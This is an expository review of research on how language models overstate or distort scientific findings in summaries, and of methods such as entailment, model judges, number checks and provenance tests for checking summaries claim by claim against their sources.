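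Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for preferring Claude is weaker than this suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet the study reports a significant difference only for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047, against 0.064 for Claude). Neither p-value is below the study's threshold of 0.025, which the researchers had lowered to allow for multiple tests.

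The claim that newer models do worse also needs qualifying. On the medical abstracts with the simple prompt, LLaMA's net count rose from 31 in version 2 to 69 in version 3.3, and Claude's rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. But in the GPT series, the count rose from 30 for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5.

### Prompts and temperature

The accuracy prompt, which instructed the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, made the odds of a generalised conclusion 1.90 times as high as with the simple prompt (95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's net count rose from 26 to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its count falling from 11 to 4. A prompt to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

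Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Length is another possible explanation. A single present-tense result makes a summary count as generalised, so if the accuracy prompt led models to write longer summaries, more summaries would count as generalised even if their sentences were no broader. The analysis controlled for temperature, prompt and test round, but not for length.

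Newer models seem to respond better to careful instructions. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also varied the instructions in a side test on 120 source texts. Raters preferred the human summary on faithfulness 74% of the time when the models received a single sentence asking for a summary, and 68% when they received a detailed prompt with quality criteria. The figure was 65% when the models first listed the source's main claims with supporting evidence, and 64% when they checked a draft against the source and revised it. The gains are modest, the sample is small, and the raters judged faithfulness as a whole rather than scope, but there is no sign here that asking for care backfires in general.

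The evidence on temperature is also mixed. In the 2025 study, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, an estimate based on 400 summaries at the lower setting. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect on faithfulness, with human win rates of 68% at 0 and 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word tended to raise certainty, which is another reason not to rely on temperature alone. Many chat products also don't let users change it.

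### Comparison with summaries by experts

People also overstate research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of new clinical studies, written by specialists for other doctors. Its summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70).

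That figure pools six sets of 100 summaries, four of which came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The separate odds ratios were about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The experimenters did not include Claude in this comparison.

*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard. Its writers know the field and, unlike a university press office, have little reason to promote a finding. According to earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues, people exaggerate around 30% of scientific findings when they report them in the media. The models did worse than careful specialists in this experiment, but it does not show how they compare with the news stories that most people would otherwise read.

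### What the coding measures

In practice, the generalised label depends mostly on verb tense. In the study's breakdown of the older models' changes by type, the number of specific cases equals the number of shifts from past to present tense under every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had 41 of each with the simple prompt. The definitions make this likely, since generic statements are always in the present tense and recommendations usually are.

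The measure therefore misses some broadening. GPT-4 Turbo turned 51 non-generic conclusions into generic ones, more than its 41 specific cases. An abstract with any present-tense result already counted as generalised, so a new generic statement in its summary made no difference. This affects the multidisciplinary journals most. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were already generalised, including 20 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. The measure could detect a broader claim in only the remaining 12 multidisciplinary abstracts, so the results mainly concern medicine.

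Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. A large trial might well support "statins reduce heart attacks", and a reader deciding whether to take a statin wants to know what the drug does now. Grawitch argues in a blog post on the study, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. This is a fair objection to treating every case as harmful, but it is weaker when applied to source fidelity, which does not depend on whether the broader claim is true. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly consider any departure from the paper's scope a problem if a user asks only for a summary.

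A bigger limitation is that all ten models are now at least a generation old, and results already differed greatly between models of the same period. A literature search found no replication of the study on models released in 2026. The rates should therefore not be applied to current systems, although the same method could be used to test any of them.

### Whether the wording matters to readers

Many of the coded cases matter little unless readers take "lowered" and "lowers" to mean different things. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether they do, using 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine journals. They wrote each conclusion as a generic statement, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The raters were 192 laypeople, 240 people with higher degrees (mostly in psychology and biomedicine), and two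 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 50 times each. They rated how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was.

On the five-point scale, people rated a claim as 0.36 points less broad on average when it was in the past tense, and 0.30 points less broad when it was hedged. Changing "was" to "is" therefore affects how people understand a result. The average probably overstates the effect on laypeople, because psychologists' ratings dropped by about half a point more than laypeople's when a generic statement was put in the past tense.

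Another experiment found no such effect. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), Clelland and Haigh compared versions of headlines about health research. Readers thought generic headlines applied slightly more widely than headlines with the word "some", but no more widely than headlines in the past tense. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want to convey limits have to state them explicitly. They also point out that generic statements are hard to disprove, because people accept them on little evidence and keep believing them despite exceptions.

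The two experiments suggest that a change of tense alone misleads lay readers only slightly, if at all. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because it also leaves out the dose and duration. The 2025 coding did not count such omissions separately.

Keeping the past tense does not seem to make claims less credible. Participants rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generic ones (by 0.05 points) and hedged claims as less credible (by 0.14). When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

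The models' ratings also matter for compiled wikis, because the next reader of a page is often a model. Both models rated generic conclusions as broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility one point higher. Putting a claim in the past tense reduced its perceived breadth less for the models than for laypeople. Using tense to mark the limits of a finding may therefore keep a specialist from reading it too broadly but have little effect on a model that answers questions from the page.

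These ratings concern single sentences without the study behind them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of the evidence in research papers on microbes and cancer, and their ratings were similar to those of experts. Where they differed, GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were slightly more lenient. Models seem to judge the strength of a result better when they have the paper than when they have only its conclusion.

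### Human and model summaries in 2026

Liu and colleagues' main experiment is a more current comparison, though it measures faithfulness in general rather than breadth of claims. It covered 1,820 source texts of five kinds: Chinese web novels, research papers retold as news for the public, groups of news articles on one event, recorded scientific talks, and EU legal documents in 24 languages. For each text, three annotators saw the source, one human summary and five model summaries in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

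Annotators ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, depending on the model. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence.

The human summaries had been public for some time, so the models might have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues therefore paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead in faithfulness grew on all five kinds of text, including from 0.37 to 0.45 points on the research papers.

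Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and had language models grade the summaries, with no model grading its own. Human-written summaries scored higher for faithfulness than model-written ones, by 0.26 points for the shortest papers and 0.57 for the longest. Experiments that use only abstracts, as most of the 2025 study did, may therefore miss part of the problem.

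### When only the source counts as evidence

Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods to check the summaries' atomic claims. By default, a claim passed if either the source or a web search supported it, and human summaries scored higher on average. In a second test, they switched off the web search, so only the source counted.

On four of the five kinds of text, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher than model summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. On research papers retold for the public, all five models scored higher than the human texts, averaging 0.741 against 0.689. Liu and colleagues attribute this to journalists using background knowledge to explain findings, which adds facts that are true but not in the paper. The human score recovered when evidence from the web was counted again.

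They regard this as a flaw in source-only checking, because it penalises useful explanation. They are right if the aim is to measure truth or usefulness, but measuring source fidelity requires the source-only test. By that standard, the models stayed closer to the papers than the journalists did. Human annotators rated the human versions of this kind of text as more faithful, so they probably did not object to accurate background.

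The exact scores may be inaccurate. Official human-written summaries of EU laws scored only 0.850 when the source was the sole evidence. It is unlikely that 15% of their claims have no basis in the law, so part of the shortfall is probably due to checker error. GPT-5.4 was the checker in all four methods and also one of the five models tested.

### Numbers and invented claims

In a small demonstration in the same paper, Liu and colleagues gave an unpublished paper of their own to the five 2026 models and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. The prompt told the models not to alter quantities or go beyond what the paper stated. The experimenters counted eight errors across the five abstracts, with at least one in each. Claude wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures when it used seven, and named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators. The paper gave a range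 for four checking methods together, and Qwen assigned part of that range to one of them.

At least one of the eight is debatable, even though the experimenters were checking a summary of their own paper. Gemini wrote that models grading their own work inflate their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. The experimenters marked this as a reversal because the paper's discussion emphasises coherence and conciseness. But the paper's table shows that the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness also shrank for all five models once self-grading was allowed.

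Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, studied summaries of clinical trials, where errors could affect treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. This produced 1,800 summaries. Williams set the temperature to 0 and instructed the models to write 150 to 200 words, use only information from the trial record, and acknowledge missing data instead of filling gaps.

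One person then graded 51 of the summaries on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Four of the average scores were:

| Dimension | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Nothing goes beyond the trial data | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | Effect sizes, percentages and other numbers are correct | 2.29 |
| Selective reporting | Good and bad findings both appear in balance | 2.71 |
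| Statistical integrity | Significance and confidence intervals are correct | 2.73 |

The remaining dimensions were coverage of the main outcomes and representation of risks. Williams reports averages rather than error rates, but the averages imply a minimum number of summaries that lost marks. With whole-number grades, a mean of 1.55 is only possible if at least 23 of the 51 summaries received the lowest grade for unsupported claims. Likewise, at least 18 must have lost marks for their numbers, a count that includes small imprecisions. No second person checked the grades, so a stricter or more lenient reader might have given quite different ones.

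Williams's example of an unsupported claim is an explanation, absent from the trial record, of how a drug works. Journalists add this sort of background. The grades do not separate accurate background from invention, but they show that the summaries included outside information despite an explicit ban.

Williams also tried giving the models ten related research abstracts alongside each trial record. The share of sentences that passed an automatic entailment check rose by 1.3 percentage points. We can infer little from this about unsupported claims, the most common fault, because the main automatic score had almost no correlation with the human grades for them (−0.06).

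None of these experiments measured how often a summary omits a paper's stated limitations. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the lower marks for informativeness in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Overstatement in the abstract itself

Some of the loss happens before a model reads anything, because many systems are given only the abstract when the full text is behind a paywall. The abstract usually includes fewer of a paper's doubts than the discussion section does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared abstracts with discussions in about 14,000 articles from eight journals. An open model, GPT-OSS 120B, read each article in full, identified its main result, and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions stated it.

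In six of the eight journals, the discussion stated the result least strongly. The strongest version was sometimes in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and sometimes in the conclusions. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. A summary of the abstract alone could therefore reproduce its claims exactly and still state the result more strongly than the paper as a whole.

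The ratings all come from one model, and the articles from one publisher, MDPI. Thelwall reasonably argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how a model would interpret the text. But each passage was labelled with its section, which may have biased the model towards rating discussions as cautious. Removing the labels would have made a better test. The model also wrote no summaries, so the study shows a risk to them but does not measure an effect.

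Similarly, *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that 52.5% of abstracts of papers that evaluate AI generalise from the models tested to AI as a whole. In its hypothetical example, a clinical study tests a small model without tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A faithful summary of such an abstract would repeat the overgeneralisation, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

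Models may be more likely than researchers to reuse an abstract's wording. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compared very short summaries by five open models with about 35,600 written by researchers in annotated bibliographies. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. A writer who rephrases less is also less likely to tone down a claim that the abstract overstated, so close wording does not guarantee fidelity.

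Abstracts in machine learning have also become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "show" and "prove" hardly changed. The paper describes this as consistent with models removing hedges as they help researchers write. The timing alone cannot establish that, and an earlier study cited by Thelwall found that hedging in the journal *Science* had already fallen between 1997 and 2021.

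## Checking each claim in a summary against its source

Liu and colleagues checked summaries claim by claim, and Williams scored each sentence of a trial summary for entailment. Both used a version of the support check. A full check has five steps:

1. Split the summary into atomic claims.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find the passages in the source that bear on it.
4. Label it supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported.
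5. Combine the labels into a score.

Suppose a model summarises the drug A paper as follows: "The trial of drug A enrolled 412 people. It lowered systolic pressure by 7.6 mmHg more than placebo, worked in older adults with hypertension, and had few side effects." Grammatically, "it" could be the trial, so the second step has to replace the word with "drug A". The remaining steps might then give these results:

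| Claim | What the paper reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trial of drug A enrolled 412 people. | 412 adults | Supported |
| Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 7.6 mmHg more than placebo. | 4.1 mmHg | Contradicted |
| Drug A lowered systolic pressure in older adults with hypertension. | Only mild hypertension | Partly supported |
| Drug A had few side effects. | Nothing | Unsupported |

The usual score is the supported share:

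supported share = supported claims / all claims

The supported share here is 1/4, or 0.25. Counting a partly supported claim as half raises it to 0.375. Some researchers score whole sentences instead. *PrefixNLI* (2025), for example, reports the proportion of summary sentences that the source entails. The same summary gets 0.5 by that method, because the source entails the first of its two sentences but not the second. Supported shares from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count in the same way.

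The number of claims also depends on the splitting tool. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four tools on the same sentences. DnD extracted claims from 96.5% of the sentences, for a total of 29,036, while VeriScore extracted claims from only 40.4%, for a total of 7,475.

Text with citations, such as a wiki page, has two further scores:

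citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help support their sentence / all citations

If a page has four sentences and the cited passages fully support three, its citation recall is 0.75. If one of its five citations is to an unrelated trial and the other four help support their sentences, its citation precision is 0.8. Neither score measures omission, despite the name "recall", so a page without the stroke caveat could still score 1 on both.

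A claim can also fail because the checker looked at the wrong passage. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 claims from logic problems where the claim did not follow from its cited premises. Of these claims, 191 (83%) did follow from the full set of original premises, so they were sound but badly cited. A checker that sees only part of a page can also wrongly reject a supported claim, as happened in Cochran's comparison of RAG with a wiki.

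### How splitting can delete a qualifier

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the first two steps, splitting and rewording, as complementary, because splitting divides a sentence and rewording adds the context each piece needs. According to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), however, splitting can miss claims or invent new ones, and rewording can add information the source does not support. In one case Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed by hand, a claim gave the wrong meaning to "these technologies", and the model that checked the split accepted the claim.

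Splitting a summary into claims can hide whether the summary kept the scope of its source. For example, a faithful summary might include the sentence "In adults aged 65 or over with mild hypertension, drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4.1 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks." A tool that allows one fact per claim might produce "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4.1 mmHg more than placebo" and put the age, severity and duration in separate claims. The first claim is broader than the summary sentence, and the tool would extract the same claim from a summary that had left out the age, severity and duration. A checker would give this claim the same verdict in both cases, rejection if it is strict and acceptance if it is lenient, so it could not distinguish the faithful summary from the overgeneralised one.

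Splitting a summary into separate claims can also hide swapped results. Suppose another trial found a fall of 6 mmHg in men and 2 mmHg in women, and a summary reversed the two. If the tool extracts "the drug lowered pressure by 6 mmHg", "the drug lowered pressure by 2 mmHg", "the trial included men" and "the trial included women", all four claims pass because none of them links a result to a group.

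One remedy is to keep the qualifiers in the claim, as VeriScore does, but then one wrong qualifier fails the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the tool extracts a core statement of subject, relation and object, and attaches each qualifier to it as a separate part. The checking model sees all the parts together but marks which of them are wrong. The score is the fraction of parts that are supported. If a summary of the drug A paper had everything right except "12 months" for "12 weeks", the core statement, the age and the severity would pass and the duration would fail, giving 0.75 where VeriScore would give 0.

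Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested how well three tools split 200 long GPT-4 answers into facts. A model judge found that 98.5% of the facts TriQua extracted kept the meaning of the answer, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker, which reduces each fact to a subject, relation and object with no qualifiers. By that judge's count, about 7% of RefChecker's facts misrepresented the answer before anyone compared them with a source. A second judge was stricter but ranked the tools in the same order.

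*TriQua* protects only the qualifiers that the summary contains. If the summarising model dropped "with mild hypertension", there is nothing to attach.

Claims can also be checked whole, without splitting them. On a collection of short claims supplied with their evidence, this gave an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 86.2 with the largest model tested, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. The gap was wider with a smaller model, at 87.6 against 83.5. Splitting made the check too strict, because a claim was rejected if any one of its parts was rejected.

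For summaries of several sentences, the evidence favours splitting. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared its checker with a single model that read each news summary whole. The checker was right about 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. AI agents did this error analysis and no person checked it. Still, the two results are compatible. It seems sensible to split a summary into sentences, and to split a sentence further only if each piece keeps its qualifiers.

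### How checkers choose a label

The oldest automatic scores, such as ROUGE, count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. They are poor at finding errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers planted errors in summaries and ROUGE sometimes scored the more corrupted ones higher. Researchers have developed four other families of methods since about 2020.

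**Sentence-by-sentence entailment.** An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Developers trained these models on short texts, and Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, note that early attempts to feed in a whole document often worked badly. SummaC (2022) instead compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. In its simplest version, the score for a summary of n sentences is

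score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ)

where e(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence dᵢ entails summary sentence sⱼ. Each summary sentence gets the score of its best match in the source, and the method averages these. It has trouble when support is spread over several sentences. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure, but the trial was not designed to detect effects on stroke" is faithful, yet neither sentence of the drug A paper entails all of it.

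**Trained alignment models.** AlignScore (2023) compares each summary sentence with longer chunks of the source. Its developers trained it on examples from many tasks, including paraphrase and question answering, to estimate how well two texts agree. MiniCheck (2024) is a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, and it matched GPT-4 at checking claims against a source. In November 2025, *PrefixNLI* still described a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck as the state of the art. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), MiniCheck was one of the two most stable of the six metrics tested when experimenters reworded summaries without changing their meaning.

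Question-answering methods such as QAFactEval (2022) turn phrases in the summary into questions. A model answers each question from the source, and the program compares the answer with the summary. For example, the question might be "By how much did drug A lower systolic pressure?" If the source gives 4.1 mmHg and the summary gives 7.6, the claim fails. But because the questions come from the summary, a summary that omits stroke produces no question about it. The method also needs several models, so it takes a lot of compute.

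A **model judge** is a language model that grades a claim against its source, following instructions that can list the kinds of error to look for. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for example, the prompt for judging financial summaries lists ten, including numerical errors, omitted qualifiers and overgeneralisation. The system runs GPT-4.1 twice and records an error if either run finds one.

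Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, use a checklist instead of asking a model for a single verdict. The model rates each summary from 1 to 10 on 30 questions, such as whether it states a possibility as fact or omits a condition that changes the meaning. The system averages the ratings by topic, and a small neural network trained on English examples converts the averages into a verdict. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it catches, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. On news summaries in eight languages other than English, the system scored 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a plain prompt to the same model.

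A language model used as a judge might pass a claim because it is true, even though the source does not support it. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that a ChatGPT judge was the only method tested that consistently distinguished real corrections from harmless rewording. But its performance fell when the source documents conflicted with real-world facts, which suggests that it relied partly on information from its training.

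The families can also disagree about which summariser is better. In *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) scored six systems that write abstracts for biomedical papers. Their own system came first on AlignScore and MiniCheck but fourth on SummaC. SummaC looks for a single matching sentence, so it may favour systems that copy more, and theirs copied the shortest stretches of text from the papers.

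### The best checkers in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact is the main public test of how well models check whether a source supports a claim. It contains 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. The most accurate single models on its leaderboard in November 2026 were decision models, a type that appeared this year. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text. The leader, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, had a balanced accuracy of 79.45%, and the top five were within about one point of each other.

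GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, scored 79.51% (95% interval 78.47% to 80.53%), so its lead over nimble-v4-max could be due to chance. It runs two decision models on each claim and its parts, and adds a general-purpose frontier model unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three models agree. Any of these models may also have been trained on the test's public labels.

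The accuracy scores are close together, but the checkers make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
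| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Even the strictest of the four missed about one unsupported claim in five, and the decision models missed about one in three. The results were worse on one of the most relevant datasets, in which summaries of full-length news articles are mostly right but may contain one wrong detail, much as a compiled page may contain one altered figure. Of the 57 unsupported summaries in that dataset, the first decision model caught 21 and GauntletScore caught 33.

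Stricter checking also rejects more claims that the source supports. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the first decision model accepted 88%. In a sample of these errors, many of the false alarms involved a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

### What contradiction and entailment checks let through

In the drug A example, only the altered number contradicts the paper, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would miss the other four kinds of loss. For instance, a summary that omits the stroke caveat cannot contradict it, because the summary makes no claim about stroke.

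Williams compared automatic scores with the human grades for the trial summaries. The average entailment score correlated at only 0.30 with the overall grade, and the contradiction score's correlations were weaker and less consistent.

A support check can in principle catch an invented side effect, a population broader than the one in the source, or a claim stated with more certainty than the source gives it, but finding a missing caveat requires an omission check.

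An entailment check may also pass the broader claim. Suppose a SummaC-style checker gives "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults" a probability of 0.9 against the first sentence of the paper and 0.05 against the second. The checker keeps the higher figure, so the claim passes. The score of 0.9 would be understandable, because removing details from a report of a single event usually leaves a sentence that is still true. If drug A lowered blood pressure in 412 adults aged 65 or over, then it lowered blood pressure in some adults. Accepting the claim is correct if "in adults" is taken to mean "in some adults".

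Readers could also take the sentence as a claim about adults in general, which the trial does not support. The working rule for entailment makes the decision harder, because a drug that works in 70-year-olds may well work in 40-year-olds.

A checker could remove the ambiguity by spelling out the broad reading before the test: "Drug A lowers blood pressure in adults of all ages, whatever the severity of their hypertension." The paper does not support that claim. But some writers who use the generic sentence mean something narrower, so this method would produce more false alarms.

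### A separate check for numbers

The simplest number check searches the source for each figure in the summary, so it would accept the misplaced 7.6 mmHg for drug A. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that such errors are common in research papers written by AI agents. They traced 256 numerical claims to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A test of whether the value appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The agents were reporting their own experiments, so these rates may not carry over to summaries of other people's work.

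A better check compares everything that gives the number its meaning. For the sentence "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 7.6 mmHg from its starting level", the comparison would look like this:

| Field | Drug A paper | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4.1 | 7.6 | Different |
| Unit | mmHg | mmHg | Same |
| Direction | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Comparison group | Placebo | The same patients before treatment | Different |
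| 95% interval | 0.6 to 7.6 | Not given | Missing |

The comparison matters even when the value is right. Blood pressure often falls in a trial's placebo group too, so a fall of 4.1 mmHg from the starting level is a different result from a fall of 4.1 mmHg more than placebo.

Recent systems use a model to extract the fields and ordinary code to compare them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately list a paper's numerical statements and where each one appears. Statements that only one model found go on a separate list of unverified items. Python code then checks the rest, for instance by testing whether the abstract agrees with the body.

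*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives exact rules for the comparison, designed for testing whether a rerun of an analysis reproduces a published result. For a reference value t and a new value x, the relative error is

ε = |x − t| / |t|

and the result counts as reproduced if ε is at most 5%. The code also allows for rounding and compares the two ends of an interval separately. These rules suit a summary only in part. By the 5% rule, 4.3 mmHg would pass for 4.1, though a summariser has no reason to change the figure at all. It would be better to accept a difference only if rounding explains it, as it does for "about 4".

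Units also need careful checking. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests data extraction from electronics datasheets, reports five matches where the program had found a unit inside a longer one, such as mV (millivolts) inside mVpp (millivolts peak to peak). All five readings were correct, but the program would have accepted a wrong unit in the same way.

General checkers can get the direction of a result wrong even when every figure is present. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) gives two examples from FActScore, a widely used method based on atomic claims. One report reused a trial's numbers but stated the opposite of its result, and got a perfect score of 1.00. Another correctly reported an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 and got 0.00.

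Number rules also cause false alarms. The rule in GauntletScore caught 29 unsupported claims on LLM-AggreFact but rejected 107 supported ones. Because supported claims are far more common in that test, these were about 0.4% of the unsupported claims and 0.5% of the supported ones, so the rule made little difference to overall accuracy. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a more cautious program that certifies a number only if the surrounding words point to one particular result and not to similar values nearby. Annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a missing certificate is a reason for a person to check the number, not proof that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

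### A separate check for scope and certainty

A scope check compares the limits on a claim in the summary and the source: population, conditions, duration, tense, and quantifiers such as "some" or "most". Peters and Chin-Yee's hand coding is one example, although it depends mainly on tense. A certainty check compares how firmly the two texts state the same finding.

Certainty is hard to score one text at a time. Belem and colleagues deliberately changed the certainty of texts and tested older models that score each text on its own. The models did not reliably detect the changes. They gave nearly every text a high score, which made it hard to tell a moderately certain sentence from a very certain one.

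Belem and colleagues propose comparing the texts directly instead. They give GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite, labeled only "Text A" and "Text B", and have it rate on a five-point scale which one states the main finding with more certainty. They then repeat the comparison with the order reversed. If the two ratings point in opposite directions, they count the pair as a tie. If the ratings agree on the direction but not the size of the difference, they use the smaller difference. The model's ratings followed the average human judgment more closely than a typical individual annotator's did, though the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

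This method detected a change in certainty in 38% to 64% of single-sentence paraphrases of scientific findings, depending on the model that wrote them. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For whole abstracts, a judge first had to match each finding with its counterpart in the rewrite. It detected changes in certainty in 15% to 25% of the matched findings, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The whole-abstract check has had no comparable test against human readers, and it has nothing to compare when the rewrite leaves a finding out.

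There is much less evidence on scope. The prompts in *From Tokens to Semantics* and the checklist by Sheth and colleagues both include lost qualifiers, but the checklist's published accuracy is for all errors combined. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of conversation summaries, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B struggled to find sentences that changed the meaning of what a speaker had said. No published test seems to measure how often a checker detects a changed quantifier, such as "most patients" where the paper has "some patients", so a high score on a general support check is currently weak evidence that a summary has kept its source's scope.

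### Source passages that fail to reproduce the answer

Many tools let a reader check an answer by having the model point to the passages it came from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested whether such passages are enough to produce the answer. In their definition, a set of sentences P from a text T is verifiable provenance for the answer to a question Q if the same model gives an equivalent answer from P alone:

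L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q)

where L is the model. They used five collections of 500 questions, each question with its own document, and asked three models to list the sentences that had contributed to each answer. The listed sentences failed to reproduce the answer in 26% of cases for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper describes this as roughly half, but the average of the three is 36%. All three models are old by now, and the rates for current ones may be lower.

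Picking the sentences most similar to the question was no more reliable. Even when the selected sentences made up 10% of the document, they failed to reproduce 22% to 51% of the answers.

The paper's own system, BLIP, first narrows the document to a small set of sentences that gives the same answer as the full document, then removes more until dropping any remaining sentence would change the answer. The remaining sentences always reproduce the answer, because the system tests them. This costs about as much as asking the original question. Removing sentences one at a time from the full document would take over two hours for a typical research paper and cost more than 100 times as much.

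A model may reproduce an answer that the passage doesn't support, either by misreading the passage the same way again or by answering without relying on it. If the model fails to reproduce the answer, the answer may still be correct, because the support may be elsewhere in the document.

The smallest sufficient passage also tends to leave out caveats. If the question is how much drug A lowers blood pressure, the first sentence of the paper is enough to reproduce "about 4 mmHg". BLIP would remove the sentence about stroke because it doesn't change that answer, so a reader who checked only the remaining passage would miss it.

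## Finding what a summary left out

A support check covers only the claims a summary makes, so it cannot detect facts the summary left out. A reviewer can compare a wrong number with the source, but will notice a missing caveat only if they know what the summary should have included.

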